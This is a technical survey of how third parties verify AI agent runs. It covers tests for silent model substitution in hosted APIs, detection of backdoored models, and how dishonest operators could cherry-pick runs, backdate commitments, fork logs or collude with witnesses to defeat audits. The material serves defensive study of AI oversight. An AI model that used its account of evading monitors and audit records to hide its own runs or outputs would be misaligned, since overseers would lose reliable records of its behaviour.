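The receipt hash ties the measurement to one authorisation, so the same configuration gives a different result under every receipt. This prevents reuse, but the verifier can't look up the result in a list of approved configurations and needs the separate parts to compare the configuration against the list. As written, the formula is also circular if the receipt contains the commitment, because each hash then depends on the other. An implementer would have to leave the commitment out of the receipt hash used here.

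When the recomputed value differs, the draft classifies the change as a "malicious substitution" if the model name, prompt hash or runtime configuration hash has changed. It classifies the change as a "provider update" if the name is the same and the version has changed. The draft distinguishes the two because companies that host models sometimes replace the model behind a fixed name, and treating every replacement as an attack would stop honest agents at each maintenance cycle.

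The verifier always blocks a malicious substitution. By default, a provider update halts the agent until the user explicitly approves the new version, but the operator can choose to block the update instead. The user's approval is similar to a change notice, except that it comes after the provider has made the change.

The evidence consists entirely of labels and hashes, which can't show why somebody made a change. A few examples show how the categories can go wrong:

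| Event | What differs | Category under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider releases a new version under the same name | Version | Provider update |
| The operator installs its own altered model and changes only the version | Version | Provider update |
| The operator corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt | Prompt hash | Malicious substitution |
| Someone replaces the weights and keeps both labels | Possibly nothing | None |

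Nelson introduces the commitment to stop an operator from secretly substituting a fine-tuned model, meaning one altered by further training. But none of the five values has to be a digest of the model's weights. Unless the runtime configuration hash covers the weights, an operator can substitute the model, keep the old name and version, and still pass the test. The draft allows for attestation by protected hardware, but the attestation covers only what is measured.

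The draft is also inconsistent, because one passage requires the verifier to report any mismatch as a malicious substitution, while the next introduces the separate category for provider updates. Two programs that follow different passages would return different answers for the same evidence.

Blocking an unexplained change to the prompt is reasonable whatever the motive. The verifier can report that the prompt changed after the user signed and that no notice covers the change. A claim of malice needs other evidence, such as access logs, messages between employees, or signs that somebody tried to conceal the change. A false accusation could harm an operator who had only corrected a spelling mistake.

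### Drift checks on stored decisions

A verifier can also test whether an old decision would come out the same way if a program repeated it. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, describes a control system that keeps a certificate for each action of an agent. The certificate contains the proposed action, the policy decision, any human approval and the evidence of what followed. To check it later, the system recomputes four things: the standard description of the action, the risk assessment, the policy snapshot and the manifest, a list of the evidence with its digest. (Wang calls this procedure replay, though it has nothing to do with replay attacks.)

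The check can fail in four ways:

- Evidence needed for the recomputation is missing.
- The manifest does not match the recomputed one.
- The policy snapshot has drifted.
- The risk assessment has changed materially.

A manifest mismatch suggests that the stored evidence has changed or that the program now encodes it differently. A legitimate policy update can make a genuine old certificate show policy drift, because the system compares the stored state with one recomputed under its current rules. To decide whether the action broke the rules, the auditor still needs the policy that applied at the time. The risk check may reveal that a small change in the rules leads to a different decision, which digests cannot show.

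Wang tested the system on 96 traces, made by running 24 templates through four kinds of agent software. With all parts in place, the manifest was stable in every trace. When Wang removed the part that handles commitments and attestations, no manifest was stable, and the share of actions with a complete proof fell from 100% to 70.8%. The system still handled every action correctly, for example by allowing it, blocking it or sending it to a person. A system can therefore make good decisions and be unable to show later what it based them on. The experiment doesn't measure how often the four checks detect a changed policy or raise a false alarm. Wang also withholds the scenarios and thresholds, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

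### Hosted models

Many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. The customer only exchanges text with a named service, so the model part of the digest is just a hash of that name and perhaps a version. If the provider changes the weights but keeps the name and version, the committed, observed and approved values still match.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a hosted model can change. The provider may train it further, store its weights at lower precision to save money, or edit a system prompt that customers cannot see. A different graphics processor or software library, or a routing error, can also affect the output. The paper cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok on X. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded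 Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected the problem. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a test for such changes that needs only the returned text. A language model produces text in small units called tokens. At a temperature near zero, it almost always picks the token with the highest score, so a slight change to the model usually doesn't change the answer. On some inputs, however, two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, and the answers vary. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make the answers the same every time.

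The test finds such inputs by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tried. The test then samples the chosen inputs repeatedly to establish a baseline, and later compares new answers with that baseline. In experiments with deliberately altered models, it performed about as well as methods that read the model's token probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. The test was also applied to 131 services from 34 providers.

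This method detects only changes from the baseline. If the provider was already running a cheaper model on the first day, that model becomes the baseline and the test will not detect it. After a change, the tester may have to search for new inputs, because different tokens may now be tied. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of prompts for all services.

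The fingerprint method also limits false alarms from repeated testing. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate that runs every day for a year has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm, if the days are independent. The method instead uses e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. In the usual construction, a monitor multiplies them as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product reaches 100. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

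### Statistical tests of model identity

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test of whether a service runs the advertised model, and assumes that the auditor can run a trusted copy for comparison. The test is designed to detect any difference in behaviour, whether from lower precision, further training, an added prompt or a different model, so a positive result does not identify the cause. It also allows for a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. The audit prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognised them could send them to the genuine model.

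*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the opposite difficulty, that honest providers run the same model with different settings. The auditor again needs the model's weights. For each answer, the test calculates how surprising the text is under the claimed model, subtracts the expected surprise, and divides by the standard deviation. Changes in settings tend to shift the whole batch's scores, so the test uses the single temperature that best centres the scores. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold calibrated on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

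The highest false-alarm rate among 26 honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it was 6.9%. Each audit used 200 requests. To measure detection, the study mixed answers from other models into answers it generated with the genuine model. The table shows how often the test detected the mixture when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and a substitute had answered 10% of the requests.

| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
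| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

For Gemma, detection ranged from 89% to 100%. The weak results all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same size. With the longer answers, the test failed to detect the version from the developer's platform even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered a quarter of the requests. The test therefore performs worst on rollbacks, in which a provider quietly returns to its previous release. The false-alarm rates don't apply to services known to use very low precision, add their own prompt or ignore the requested temperature, because the 26 services exclude these.

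Zhou takes a simpler approach and compares texts directly. In a study of nine models from seven providers, Zhou set the temperature to 0, repeated the same prompts, and made 15,120 pairwise comparisons between answers. One measure counts the characters that match position by position. On average, 54% matched when both answers came from the same model and 11% when they came from different ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always repeated itself, with 99% of characters matching, while Kimi K2.5 reached only 17%. (Zhou describes 100 prompts with ten repetitions for each model, which would require 9,000 calls, but reports 5,400.)

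The averages differ clearly, but individual comparisons overlap. Zhou measures the separation with Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect test. The best result was 0.592, for a measure of shared words, so its rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 41%.

For matching characters, J (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) was 0.572. Zhou estimates elsewhere that at most about 2% of pairs from different models exceed a reasonable threshold. If that also holds for the threshold behind this J, the detection rate is at least 98% and the false-alarm rate is at least 0.98 − 0.572, or about 41%, so most errors would be false alarms against honest agents. Requiring an agent to pass ten comparisons in a row would be worse, because an honest agent would succeed only about 0.5% of the time if the comparisons were independent.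 A verifier would do better to count the failures and compare the count with the model's own normal rate, which differs greatly between Haiku and Kimi.

Zhou also tested versions of three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that had been given hidden backdoors through further training. Ten prompts were enough to detect 99% of the backdoored models. It is hard to judge the method from this result without knowing how often unmodified copies fail the same test.

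Passing many comparisons does limit how different a substitute can be. If α is the accepted risk of error and all n prompts pass, then the share of prompts on which the substitute would fail is at most

`1 − α^(1/n)`

With 50 prompts and a 1% risk, the limit is about 9%, and with 200 prompts it is 2.3%. These limits hold only if the test prompts are a random sample of the real ones. A backdoor that reacts to one supplier's name could easily affect less than 2.3% of real prompts, so even the 200-prompt test could miss it.

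### The share of alarms that are real

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when changes are rare. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 runs used a changed configuration. A test that detects 90% of changes raises 4.5 correct alarms on average. If it also raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 995 runs, that adds 9.95. Only 4.5 of the 14.45 alarms are real, or about 31%. In general, with p for the share of changed runs, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

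`share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)`

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 82% |
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 10.0 | 31% |
| 90% | 6.9% | 4.5 | 68.7 | 6% |
| 98% | 41% | 4.9 | 408.0 | 1% |

The third row uses the highest false-alarm rate from *API-TAIL*, and the last row uses the rates derived from Zhou's results for a single comparison. Reducing false alarms increases the share far more than improving detection does. In the second row, raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase the share only from 31% to 33%.

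The calculation depends on judging each run separately, which is often unrealistic. An *API-TAIL* audit needs 200 answers, but the invoice agent may call its model only a few times per run. The audit can raise suspicion about the service in a given week, but it can't show that a substitute answered in run 42. With partial substitution, some runs that week would have used the genuine model throughout.

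Repeating the test with new prompts can help. If the errors were independent, at the rates in the second row, about 98% of double alarms would be real, although requiring both alarms would detect only 81% of changes. But an honest provider with unusual settings may trigger the same false alarm every time. In that case, a different kind of evidence, such as the provider's deployment log, is more useful than a third round of prompts.

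## When the signer is dishonest

The tests of freshness, binding and configuration assume that the operator signs an accurate account of what happened. But the operator of the invoice agent holds the signing key, so it can sign statements that are false, late or selective. It also writes the run numbers, hashes and digests in those statements, so it can make them match.

### What a key holder can do

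As in the audit without a log entry, an operator that has watched run 42 fail can write and sign the "pre-commitment" afterwards, copying in the genuine 14:04 challenge but leaving out the requirement to check the payment. The operator then signs a run record that contains the hash of this pre-commitment.

The operator can also sign two histories of the same run. The auditor gets a chain of entries that ends in a failed check, and the insurer gets one that ends in a pass. Both chains have the right run number, start from the same pre-commitment and end with a valid closing entry. Neither reader can find a fault without seeing the other's copy.

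A simpler option is for the operator to omit the failed run. If the operator assigns the run numbers, it can discard the run's record and reuse its number, 42, for the next run.

Finally, the operator can perform many runs and show one. If each run passes with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of N runs passes is

`1 − (1 − p)^N`

| Chance of passing per run | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
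| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A pass is much weaker evidence of a good agent when the operator can choose which run to show. Suppose a good agent passes 95% of the time and a poor one 20%. If each runs once, the good agent is 4.75 times as likely to pass. If the operator can show the best of ten runs, the good agent is almost certain to produce a pass and the poor one does so 89% of the time, so the ratio falls to 1.12.

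A dishonest operator can run several copies of an agent under a single pre-commitment. For example, the operator could start ten copies at 14:05, all as run 42, and file the record of one that passes, and nothing in that record would be false. Ten copies of the invoice agent would make ten payments, which the payment provider would notice, but an agent that only writes reports or answers test questions leaves no such trace.

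### Timestamps and transparency logs

An outside timestamp exposes a pre-commitment signed after the run, but only if it covers the pre-commitment separately from the result. In Alimoğlu's protocol for AI workflows, the recorder registers one commitment per step, covering the input, the output and the rule for judging the output. The ledger therefore can't show whether the recorder chose the rule before seeing the output. The protocol assumes the recorder did, and enforcing this would require a pre-commitment signed by whoever requested or dispatched the work.

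A timestamp on one digest does not show whether the operator timestamped others. Before the run, the operator could timestamp ten pre-commitments with different terms and later present the one that fits the result. A transparency log puts registered statements in one append-only sequence, where an auditor can look for the other nine.

RFC 9943, the current architecture by Birkholz and colleagues, requires every statement to name its issuer and its subject. If operators use the run as the subject, an auditor can collect everything registered about a given run. Someone other than the signer can register a statement, so a customer who has received a failing record can log it against the operator's wishes. But the log can't force an operator to register every run or tell the truth. Birkholz and colleagues state that transparency does not prevent dishonest issuers, but holds them accountable.

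The log service might be dishonest too. Besides an inclusion proof, which shows that one statement is in the log, a verifier can ask for a consistency proof. This shows that a later tree still contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The proof consists of one digest, the hash of the four new entries, because

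`root of 8 = SHA-256(1 || root of first 4 || hash of last 4)`

Here the byte 1 marks an internal node. If the service had altered one of the first four entries, a verifier could no longer compute the new root from the saved one.

RFC 9943 requires receipts to support inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional. This matters when a log service equivocates, giving different parties conflicting proofs about the same position. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft based on RFC 9943, explains that a receipt proves registration but does not by itself let an offline holder rule out equivocation. Ruling it out requires consistency proofs and log monitoring, which the draft leaves unspecified.

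The log service could keep one tree for the auditor and another for the insurer, and still give both readers valid consistency proofs, as long as it only appends to each tree. The readers would discover this only by comparing the roots they received for the same tree size.

### What witnesses add

A witness can make this comparison or store a log's state for others to compare. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package, describes an operator who deletes the records of an embarrassing day from its own hash chain and recomputes the rest. A witness that had stored the number of records and the latest hash would expose the deletion.

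Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, an experimental format for evidence about AI decisions, specifies what such a witness signs:

- the identity of the chain
- the position and hash of its last record
- the number of records
- the time of witnessing.

The verifier must accept the witness as independent of the record's producer. Different keys alone don't establish this, because one person can hold several.

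If the checks succeed, the record is labeled "AIREP-Witnessed". According to Abak, this establishes that the chain is fresh and has not been cut short, relative to the state the witness signed. It doesn't establish that the records are true or that the producer recorded every event. A compromised or colluding witness can also sign conflicting states of the same chain. To detect this, verifiers must compare states across observers or several independent witnesses, or use a log that others audit.

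Alimoğlu tested how far a registry can prevent conflicting histories without witnesses. The registry, a program on a public test blockchain, accepts only one commitment per identifier and requires each commitment to name the one before it. It rejected a second, conflicting claim about the same execution and a commitment submitted out of order. However, a recorder disconnected from the ledger could sign two branches from the same predecessor and later disclose only one. The registry could not detect the fork because it never received the other branch. Alimoğlu suggests having witnesses countersign the recorder's latest hash and exchange what they have seen, which would reveal a hidden branch if one honest witness is reachable.

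### The time before an epoch closes

Witnesses protect only what they have already recorded. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that assigns responsibility for accidents among robots and AI agents. A recorder collects their signed messages in fixed windows, called epochs, and publishes a Merkle root over the messages at the end of each epoch. If someone later deletes a message, the published root still covers it, so the verifier can tell that something is missing.

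In 450 simulated attacks that deleted evidence, the system flagged every deletion and identified the author of the missing message. It reports each party's responsibility as a range, and the range always contained the true value. Deletion therefore made the result less precise but did not clear the guilty party.

The proof behind this assumes that attacks on the record come after the epoch is sealed. Du and Chen's theorem does not cover earlier deletions, and they rely on short epochs and copies of the recorder to limit them. If the invoice agent's epochs closed on the hour, a dishonest recorder would have 52 minutes to drop run 42's record after the run ended at 14:08, but one-minute epochs would leave it a minute at most.

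Sealing also can't reveal messages that never enter the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination to an unrecorded channel, the audit could no longer trace all the causes and missed 15.7% of the responsibility. It did not assign anyone too much responsibility in any of the 1,200 simulated cases.

### Counting every run

To expose omitted runs, the verifier needs to know how many runs there should be. It can't rely on the operator's own counter, because the operator can assign the numbers after the runs. The customer can instead issue the numbers, say 42 to 51, and require a record for each by a deadline, even if the run fails or crashes. If the operator then returns only a passing record for run 47, the verifier can see that nine records are missing.

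The gaps don't show why the records are missing. The relying party can remove the incentive to hide failures by counting each unexplained gap as a failure, which makes the operator's result one pass in ten. This penalises honest operators whose servers crash, so the rules might accept outside evidence of an outage.

The sequence numbers must also have no gaps. Alimoğlu's registry requires each number to be higher than the last, which prevents backdating but doesn't reveal skipped numbers. Nobody else confirms the workflow and step that the recorder enters in the execution identifier, so a recorder can register one run twice under different descriptions, or perform ten runs under ten descriptions and show only one. A disconnected recorder can also discard an unfavorable commitment before registering it. Alimoğlu concludes that a stronger guarantee needs a limit on how long a recorder may wait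 before registering a commitment.

A counter covers only runs that receive a number. The operator could still rehearse on another machine until it finds a random seed that gives a pass, then use that seed in the numbered run. If the model's output depends only on its configuration, input and seed, the customer can prevent this by supplying the seed after the operator has logged everything else. Secretly repeating the run would then give the same result every time. Many hosted models don't offer this level of control.

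### Receipts signed by the service

An operator cannot fake a signature from a party whose key it lacks. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, therefore has the service that receives an agent's call sign the receipt. The proposed protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers the key, so the agent cannot replace it.
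2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
3. The service encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and submits it to a public log.
4. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the signatures and log proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

If the invoice agent made ten real payments under one token, a participating payment provider would issue ten receipts, and the operator could not remove nine of them from the log. However, if the agent performed the check against the invoice without calling another service, the receipts would not show the result of that check.

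Figuera acknowledges several attacks that Sello does not prevent. An agent can avoid services that issue receipts, and the owner can't tell whether an empty log means avoidance or inactivity. A service can collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. A service can also encrypt and sign an old event again, which produces different bytes. Owners discard such a copy if it matches an earlier receipt in service key, token, type of action, input, output and time to the nearest second. A dishonest service could apparently avoid this rule by writing a later time.

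The log can also return incomplete search results. If it holds twenty receipts and returns ten, all ten still pass every check. An owner who needs the full set can download the whole log, query several logs that hold the same receipts, or use a log that signs a statement that its results are complete. Sello's first version does not provide these signed statements.

Signed receipts require little storage or computation. Each takes up 467 bytes, and on a laptop Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 milliseconds to verify it, without network delays. The larger obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026 because services have no incentive to issue receipts. Regulation could change that, or payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts.

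### Stolen keys and false claims of theft

A thief with a service's signing key can forge receipts and backdate them to before the theft. Sello therefore checks revocation against the time the log added the receipt, which the thief can't choose. It rejects any receipt added at or after the key's revocation time.

Suppose someone steals the key at 13:00 and the service revokes it as of 15:00. A forged receipt dated 12:00 fails the test if it was logged at 15:30 but passes if it was logged at 14:00. If the service moves the revocation time back to 13:00, the verifier will reject the forgery along with every honest receipt logged after 13:00. Owners can also use a saved copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours, so some may learn of the revocation up to a day late.

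Abak's stricter rule removes authenticated status from all records signed with a key that the verifier treats as revoked, whatever their dates. This rejects backdated forgeries without relying on a log, but it also downgrades genuine records signed before the key was stolen.

A dishonest operator could falsely report its own key as stolen after a bad run. If the verifier accepts the report, it will no longer treat the record of that run as authenticated. Under Sello's rule, a record logged before the revocation time remains valid, so a false report works only if the operator can also backdate the revocation. Du and Chen avoid the problem by assuming that key holders may be malicious but that nobody steals keys.

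### Re-execution as a test of the recorder

Alimoğlu allows for a recorder that commits an output it did not produce, replays a commitment from an unrelated execution, or withholds an unfavorable one. Someone who doubts a recorded output can fetch the stored input, output, context and rules and re-run the step k times. They then measure how far the recorded output is in meaning from each new one. The recorded output passes if the median distance is at most 0.608.

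On questions not used to set this threshold, it accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question, a false-rejection rate of 2.2%. It wrongly accepted one of 105 pairs of answers to different questions, or 1.0%. These rates are less certain than they look because the pairs overlap. It rejected honest answers for one of the 15 questions, a rate with a 95% interval of about 1% to 30%.

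Alimoğlu then had dishonest recorders submit several kinds of false answer. The table compares the fixed threshold with one recalculated for each execution, both with five re-runs.

| Answer the recorder submitted | Correct result expected | Fixed threshold | Threshold per execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Accept | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Copied from an unrelated question | Reject | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
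| False answer to the right question | Reject | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Closest of three false answers to one trial run | Reject | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Closest of four false answers to five trial runs | Reject | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Re-execution reliably detects a replay from an unrelated question, but with the fixed threshold it misses most false answers on the right subject. One such answer reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles, yet its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115. More re-runs do not help, because they measure the distance more precisely without increasing it. Re-execution caught 3 of 29 false answers to the right question with one re-run and 2 of 29 with five.

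The threshold for each execution is the average distance between the re-runs plus one standard deviation. When honest answers vary little, this threshold is much stricter than 0.608. Three re-runs were too few, since the rule rejected 3 of 15 honest answers. With five it rejected none, but the 95% interval still allows a false-rejection rate of up to 20%. The rule is also less effective against an attacker who can skip unpromising questions, catching only 6 of the 10 answers that such an attacker would have submitted. Alimoğlu has measured this rule but not yet built it into the protocol.

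Even a perfect score would show only that the answer resembles what the step normally produces, not that the recorded output came from the run. If runs 41 and 42 had the same input and configuration, run 41's output would be plausible for run 42, and the test should accept the swap. Alimoğlu argues that a better measure of similarity can't solve this, because an attacker can target any test that a challenger can compute. Proving the output's origin requires attestation of the execution.

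Outside data cause a similar problem. When a step depends on a live reply, such as a payment provider's confirmation, the re-run uses the recorded reply. If the signer made up the confirmation, the re-run would still give a consistent result even though no payment had taken place.

Re-running the agent can raise suspicion of selective reporting because it gives an estimate of the pass rate. If the agent passes 20% of the time, twenty re-runs produce four passes on average, and the recorded pass looks lucky. But an honest operator who runs the agent only once also has a 20% chance of recording a pass, so the estimate can't show that other runs took place.

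If the recorder withholds the material needed for a re-run, Alimoğlu's test returns "unavailable". It did so in all 15 trials, five each for a missing input, output or set of rules. The result doesn't identify the cause, because a refusal, a network failure and a fault on the challenger's side look the same.

### Collusion between operator and witness

An operator and its only witness can agree on a false history and sign it together. If the witness also provides the timestamps, they can backdate a pre-commitment. They can also leave out failed runs, or show the auditor and the insurer different log states. A verifier that has only their signatures cannot detect any of this.

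A dishonest operator and witness can't change what others already hold. The verifier still has its challenge, the time it sent the challenge, and any log root it saved earlier. A rewritten log will not be consistent with that root. The payment provider has its own payment records, and re-execution can still expose an implausible output. But these checks can miss a false history that the operator and witness prepared from the start, if it includes the right challenge and a plausible output and fits the provider's records. Figuera likewise assumes that at least one service is honest, because Sello cannot detect what the operator and all the services fabricate together.

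Several witnesses make collusion harder. If there are n witnesses and the verifier requires m signatures on each log state, then two conflicting states can both qualify only if at least

`2m − n`

witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, three would have to do so. With a requirement of three signatures, one dishonest witness is enough, provided that the honest ones see different states. With a requirement of two, the operator needs no dishonest witness at all, because it can show one state to two witnesses and the other state to two more. The formula counts separate parties, so five witnesses under one company's control offer no more protection than one.

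## From failed tests to separate verdicts

Once a verifier has compared run 42's evidence with its own files, the logs and the witnesses, it has a list of passed and failed tests. The relying party has to act on the result, but a bare "rejected" could mean that a job waited too long in a queue or that somebody hid a failed payment check. The delay requires a new signature, while the hidden check requires a search for the true record. The verifier can tell the cases apart by the pattern of passed and failed tests, although no single test separates them all.

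### The decision procedure

The procedure below judges a run after it has ended. Each test returns "pass", "fail" or "not run".

```
judge(run, pre, record, notices):

    # 1. parse and authenticate
    for each statement:
        test its format, type, key and signature
        if it does not pass, leave it out of stage 2

    # 2. run every test whose inputs are available
    nonce              pre has the run number and challenge on file for run
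    single use         no earlier start used pre
    record link        record has run's number and the hash of pre,
                       and its entries connect from start to close
    if record has run's number:
        age            -1 min <= start - signing time <= 11 min
        configuration  observed digest = committed digest
    if configuration failed:
        change notice  a notice covers exactly this change
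    mark every other test "not run" and note the cause

    # 3. classify
    signature failed                        -> altered_or_forged
    nonce failed                            -> wrong_precommitment
    single use failed, other run            -> used_by_other_run
    single use failed, same run             -> repeated_start
    record link failed, other run's number  -> record_of_other_run
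    record link failed, no closing entry    -> record_incomplete
    record link failed, anything else       -> record_broken
    age failed                              -> too_old or signed_after_start
    configuration failed, notice failed     -> undeclared_change
    configuration failed, notice passed     -> declared_change

    if there is any code except repeated_start, record_incomplete
    and declared_change:
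        return "rejected" with all codes
    if there is a repeated_start or record_incomplete,
    or a required test did not run:
        return "inconclusive" with all codes
    return "accepted" with all codes
```

The change notice is required only if the configuration test fails. A complete verifier would also test whether the company had approved the configuration. The list of used pre-commitments must record which run used each one, because a second use by run 42 means something different from an earlier use by run 41.

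Only a failed signature test makes the verifier ignore a statement's contents. Without a valid signature, anyone could have written them. The verifier can still examine the other statements. For example, if the record's signature fails but the pre-commitment's is valid, the verifier can check whether an earlier run used the pre-commitment.

The age and configuration tests use the start time and the observed digest from the record. If the record belongs to another run, neither value can be used to check run 42, so the procedure marks both tests "not run".

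Krausz applies a similar rule in the October 2026 revision of the draft. A receipt can list the sources behind a factual claim, with a `pinned` field for each source that shows whether the receipt includes a digest of that source's content. If an unpinned source has a digest anyway, and the digest is malformed, the verifier reports both faults. If the `pinned` field itself is malformed, it doesn't show whether the digest should be there, so the verifier does not report an unexpected digest.

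### Seven cases and their patterns

The table shows the results for the honest run 42 and the six variations on it.

| Case | Signature | Nonce | Age | Single use | Record link | Configuration | Change notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine run | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not needed |
| Stale pre-commitment | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not needed |
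| Replay | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail (run 41) | Pass | Pass | Not needed |
| Substitution | Pass | Pass | Not run | Pass | Fail | Not run | Not run |
| Undeclared change | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Declared change | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Restart | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (run 42) | Pass | Pass | Not needed |

All seven rows differ. The verifier accepts the genuine run and the declared change. It rejects the stale pre-commitment, the replay, the substitution and the undeclared change, and returns "inconclusive" for the restart.

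The replay row assumes that run 41's pre-commitment was already in place when run 42 started. If someone swaps it in after run 42, the record link fails too.

The tests overlap so little that the others can't make up for a missing one. *Actions with Receipts* reports an experiment with a verifier that checks seven properties of an agent's receipts. With any one check removed, the verifier detected only 1.6% to 6.3% of the attacks that check was meant to catch, and it detected the other attacks as often as before.

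### What stopping at the first failure hides

Many programs return an error as soon as one test fails. The result then depends on the order of the tests, and different cases can produce the same error.

| Test at which the verifier stops | Cases it can no longer separate | Result that would separate them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single use | Replay and restart | The nonce is wrong in the replay and right in the restart |
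| Nonce | Replay and an unused pre-commitment for another run | Only the replay shows an earlier use |
| Configuration | Undeclared and declared change | Only the declared change has a notice |

Msebenzi requires verifiers to stop at the first failure. The draft has three verdicts: VALID means every check passed, INVALID means the verifier found a key and the record failed against it, and UNVERIFIABLE means the verifier could not complete its checks. Msebenzi forbids merging the last two because the user could not then tell whether the record had been rewritten or the key was unavailable.

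The prescribed order of checks partly defeats this purpose because it can give different verdicts for the same kind of alteration. Suppose someone alters the last record of a chain after the operator has signed it. If they change the arguments of a command, the arguments no longer match the record's hash of the requested action. The verifier checks that hash before the signature, so it stops and returns UNVERIFIABLE, the same verdict as for a missing key. If they change the outcome from "errored" to "executed", the hash still matches because it does not cover the outcome. The verifier then checks the signature and returns INVALID. The draft's own conformance tests accept either reason for rejecting an altered record.

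Stopping early makes more sense for a program that only has to decide whether to act. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a "continuity kernel" that decides whether a proposed change to an agent's stored memory or settings takes effect. It runs its checks in a fixed order and gives each proposal one final outcome: commit, reject, quarantine or defer. Once a check has found a permanent failure, further checks could not change the decision, though they could still help someone who wants to know what happened.

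Running every test takes little time for evidence of this size. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) tested a verifier for records of Agent2Agent, a protocol through which independent agents exchange tasks. This verifier is separate from the message verifier that accepted the wrong MRI result. A full check took a median of 1.61 milliseconds per run, and 31 milliseconds for a file with 1,000 hashed items.

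### Several failures at once

Seven tests with three possible results each give 3⁷, or 2,187, patterns. Dependencies between the tests rule out many of these, but far too many remain to name each one. The verifier therefore returns a list of reason codes, one for each finding.

If someone starts run 42 with run 41's pre-commitment and also installs configuration B, the list is `wrong_precommitment`, `used_by_other_run` and `undeclared_change`. If someone presents run 41's entire file as run 42's, the list is `wrong_precommitment`, `used_by_other_run` and `record_of_other_run`. A verifier limited to one label would have to omit the others. *Actions with Receipts* keeps the first failed check along with any secondary ones.

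If a screen has room for only one code, it should show the most urgent one, regardless of the order in which the program ran the tests. An undeclared change is urgent while the agent is still running, because the next payment may go to a supplier that isn't on the approved list. Once the agent has stopped, recovering a missing record may matter more, since logs and backups can expire.

One failure can also hide another. Suppose run 42 used configuration B without declaring it, and someone then filed run 41's record in place of run 42's. The verifier reports `record_of_other_run` and marks the configuration test "not run". Nobody will discover the undeclared change until someone finds the true record and runs the procedure again. A reader who mistook "not run" for "pass" would close the case too early.

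If a configuration test is the only failure and the verifier cannot search for a change notice, the verdict is "inconclusive", because a notice might explain the difference. But if no missing document could repair a failure, such as a wrong challenge, the verdict is "rejected" even when other tests cannot run. He and Yu use the same precedence. Their kernel defers a proposal when required evidence is unavailable, unless it can already establish a permanent failure. Without this precedence, someone could keep an invalid proposal pending by withholding a document. They checked a bounded model of the kernel across 2.8 million reachable states and found no violation of its rules. This check tests the logic of the rules, but a real implementation could still contain errors.

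### Restarts and deliberate second attempts

An accidental restart and a deliberate second attempt can leave the same evidence. If run 42 starts again at 14:07, the server may have crashed at 14:06, or the operator may have seen the check fail then, killed the process and discarded the first record. In both cases, the verifier finds the right nonce, a second start by the same run, and a complete record of the second attempt.

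A signed attempt counter can help separate them. The first entry of each attempt would contain the attempt number and the hash of the last entry from the previous attempt. The agent's software would also send each entry to a witness as it writes it. The verifier could then see how far the first attempt got. If that attempt ended before the payment, the second is probably harmless. If it ended with a failed check, the operator may have been looking for a better result. The counter is useless if the operator can reset it, because the second attempt could then also be numbered 1.

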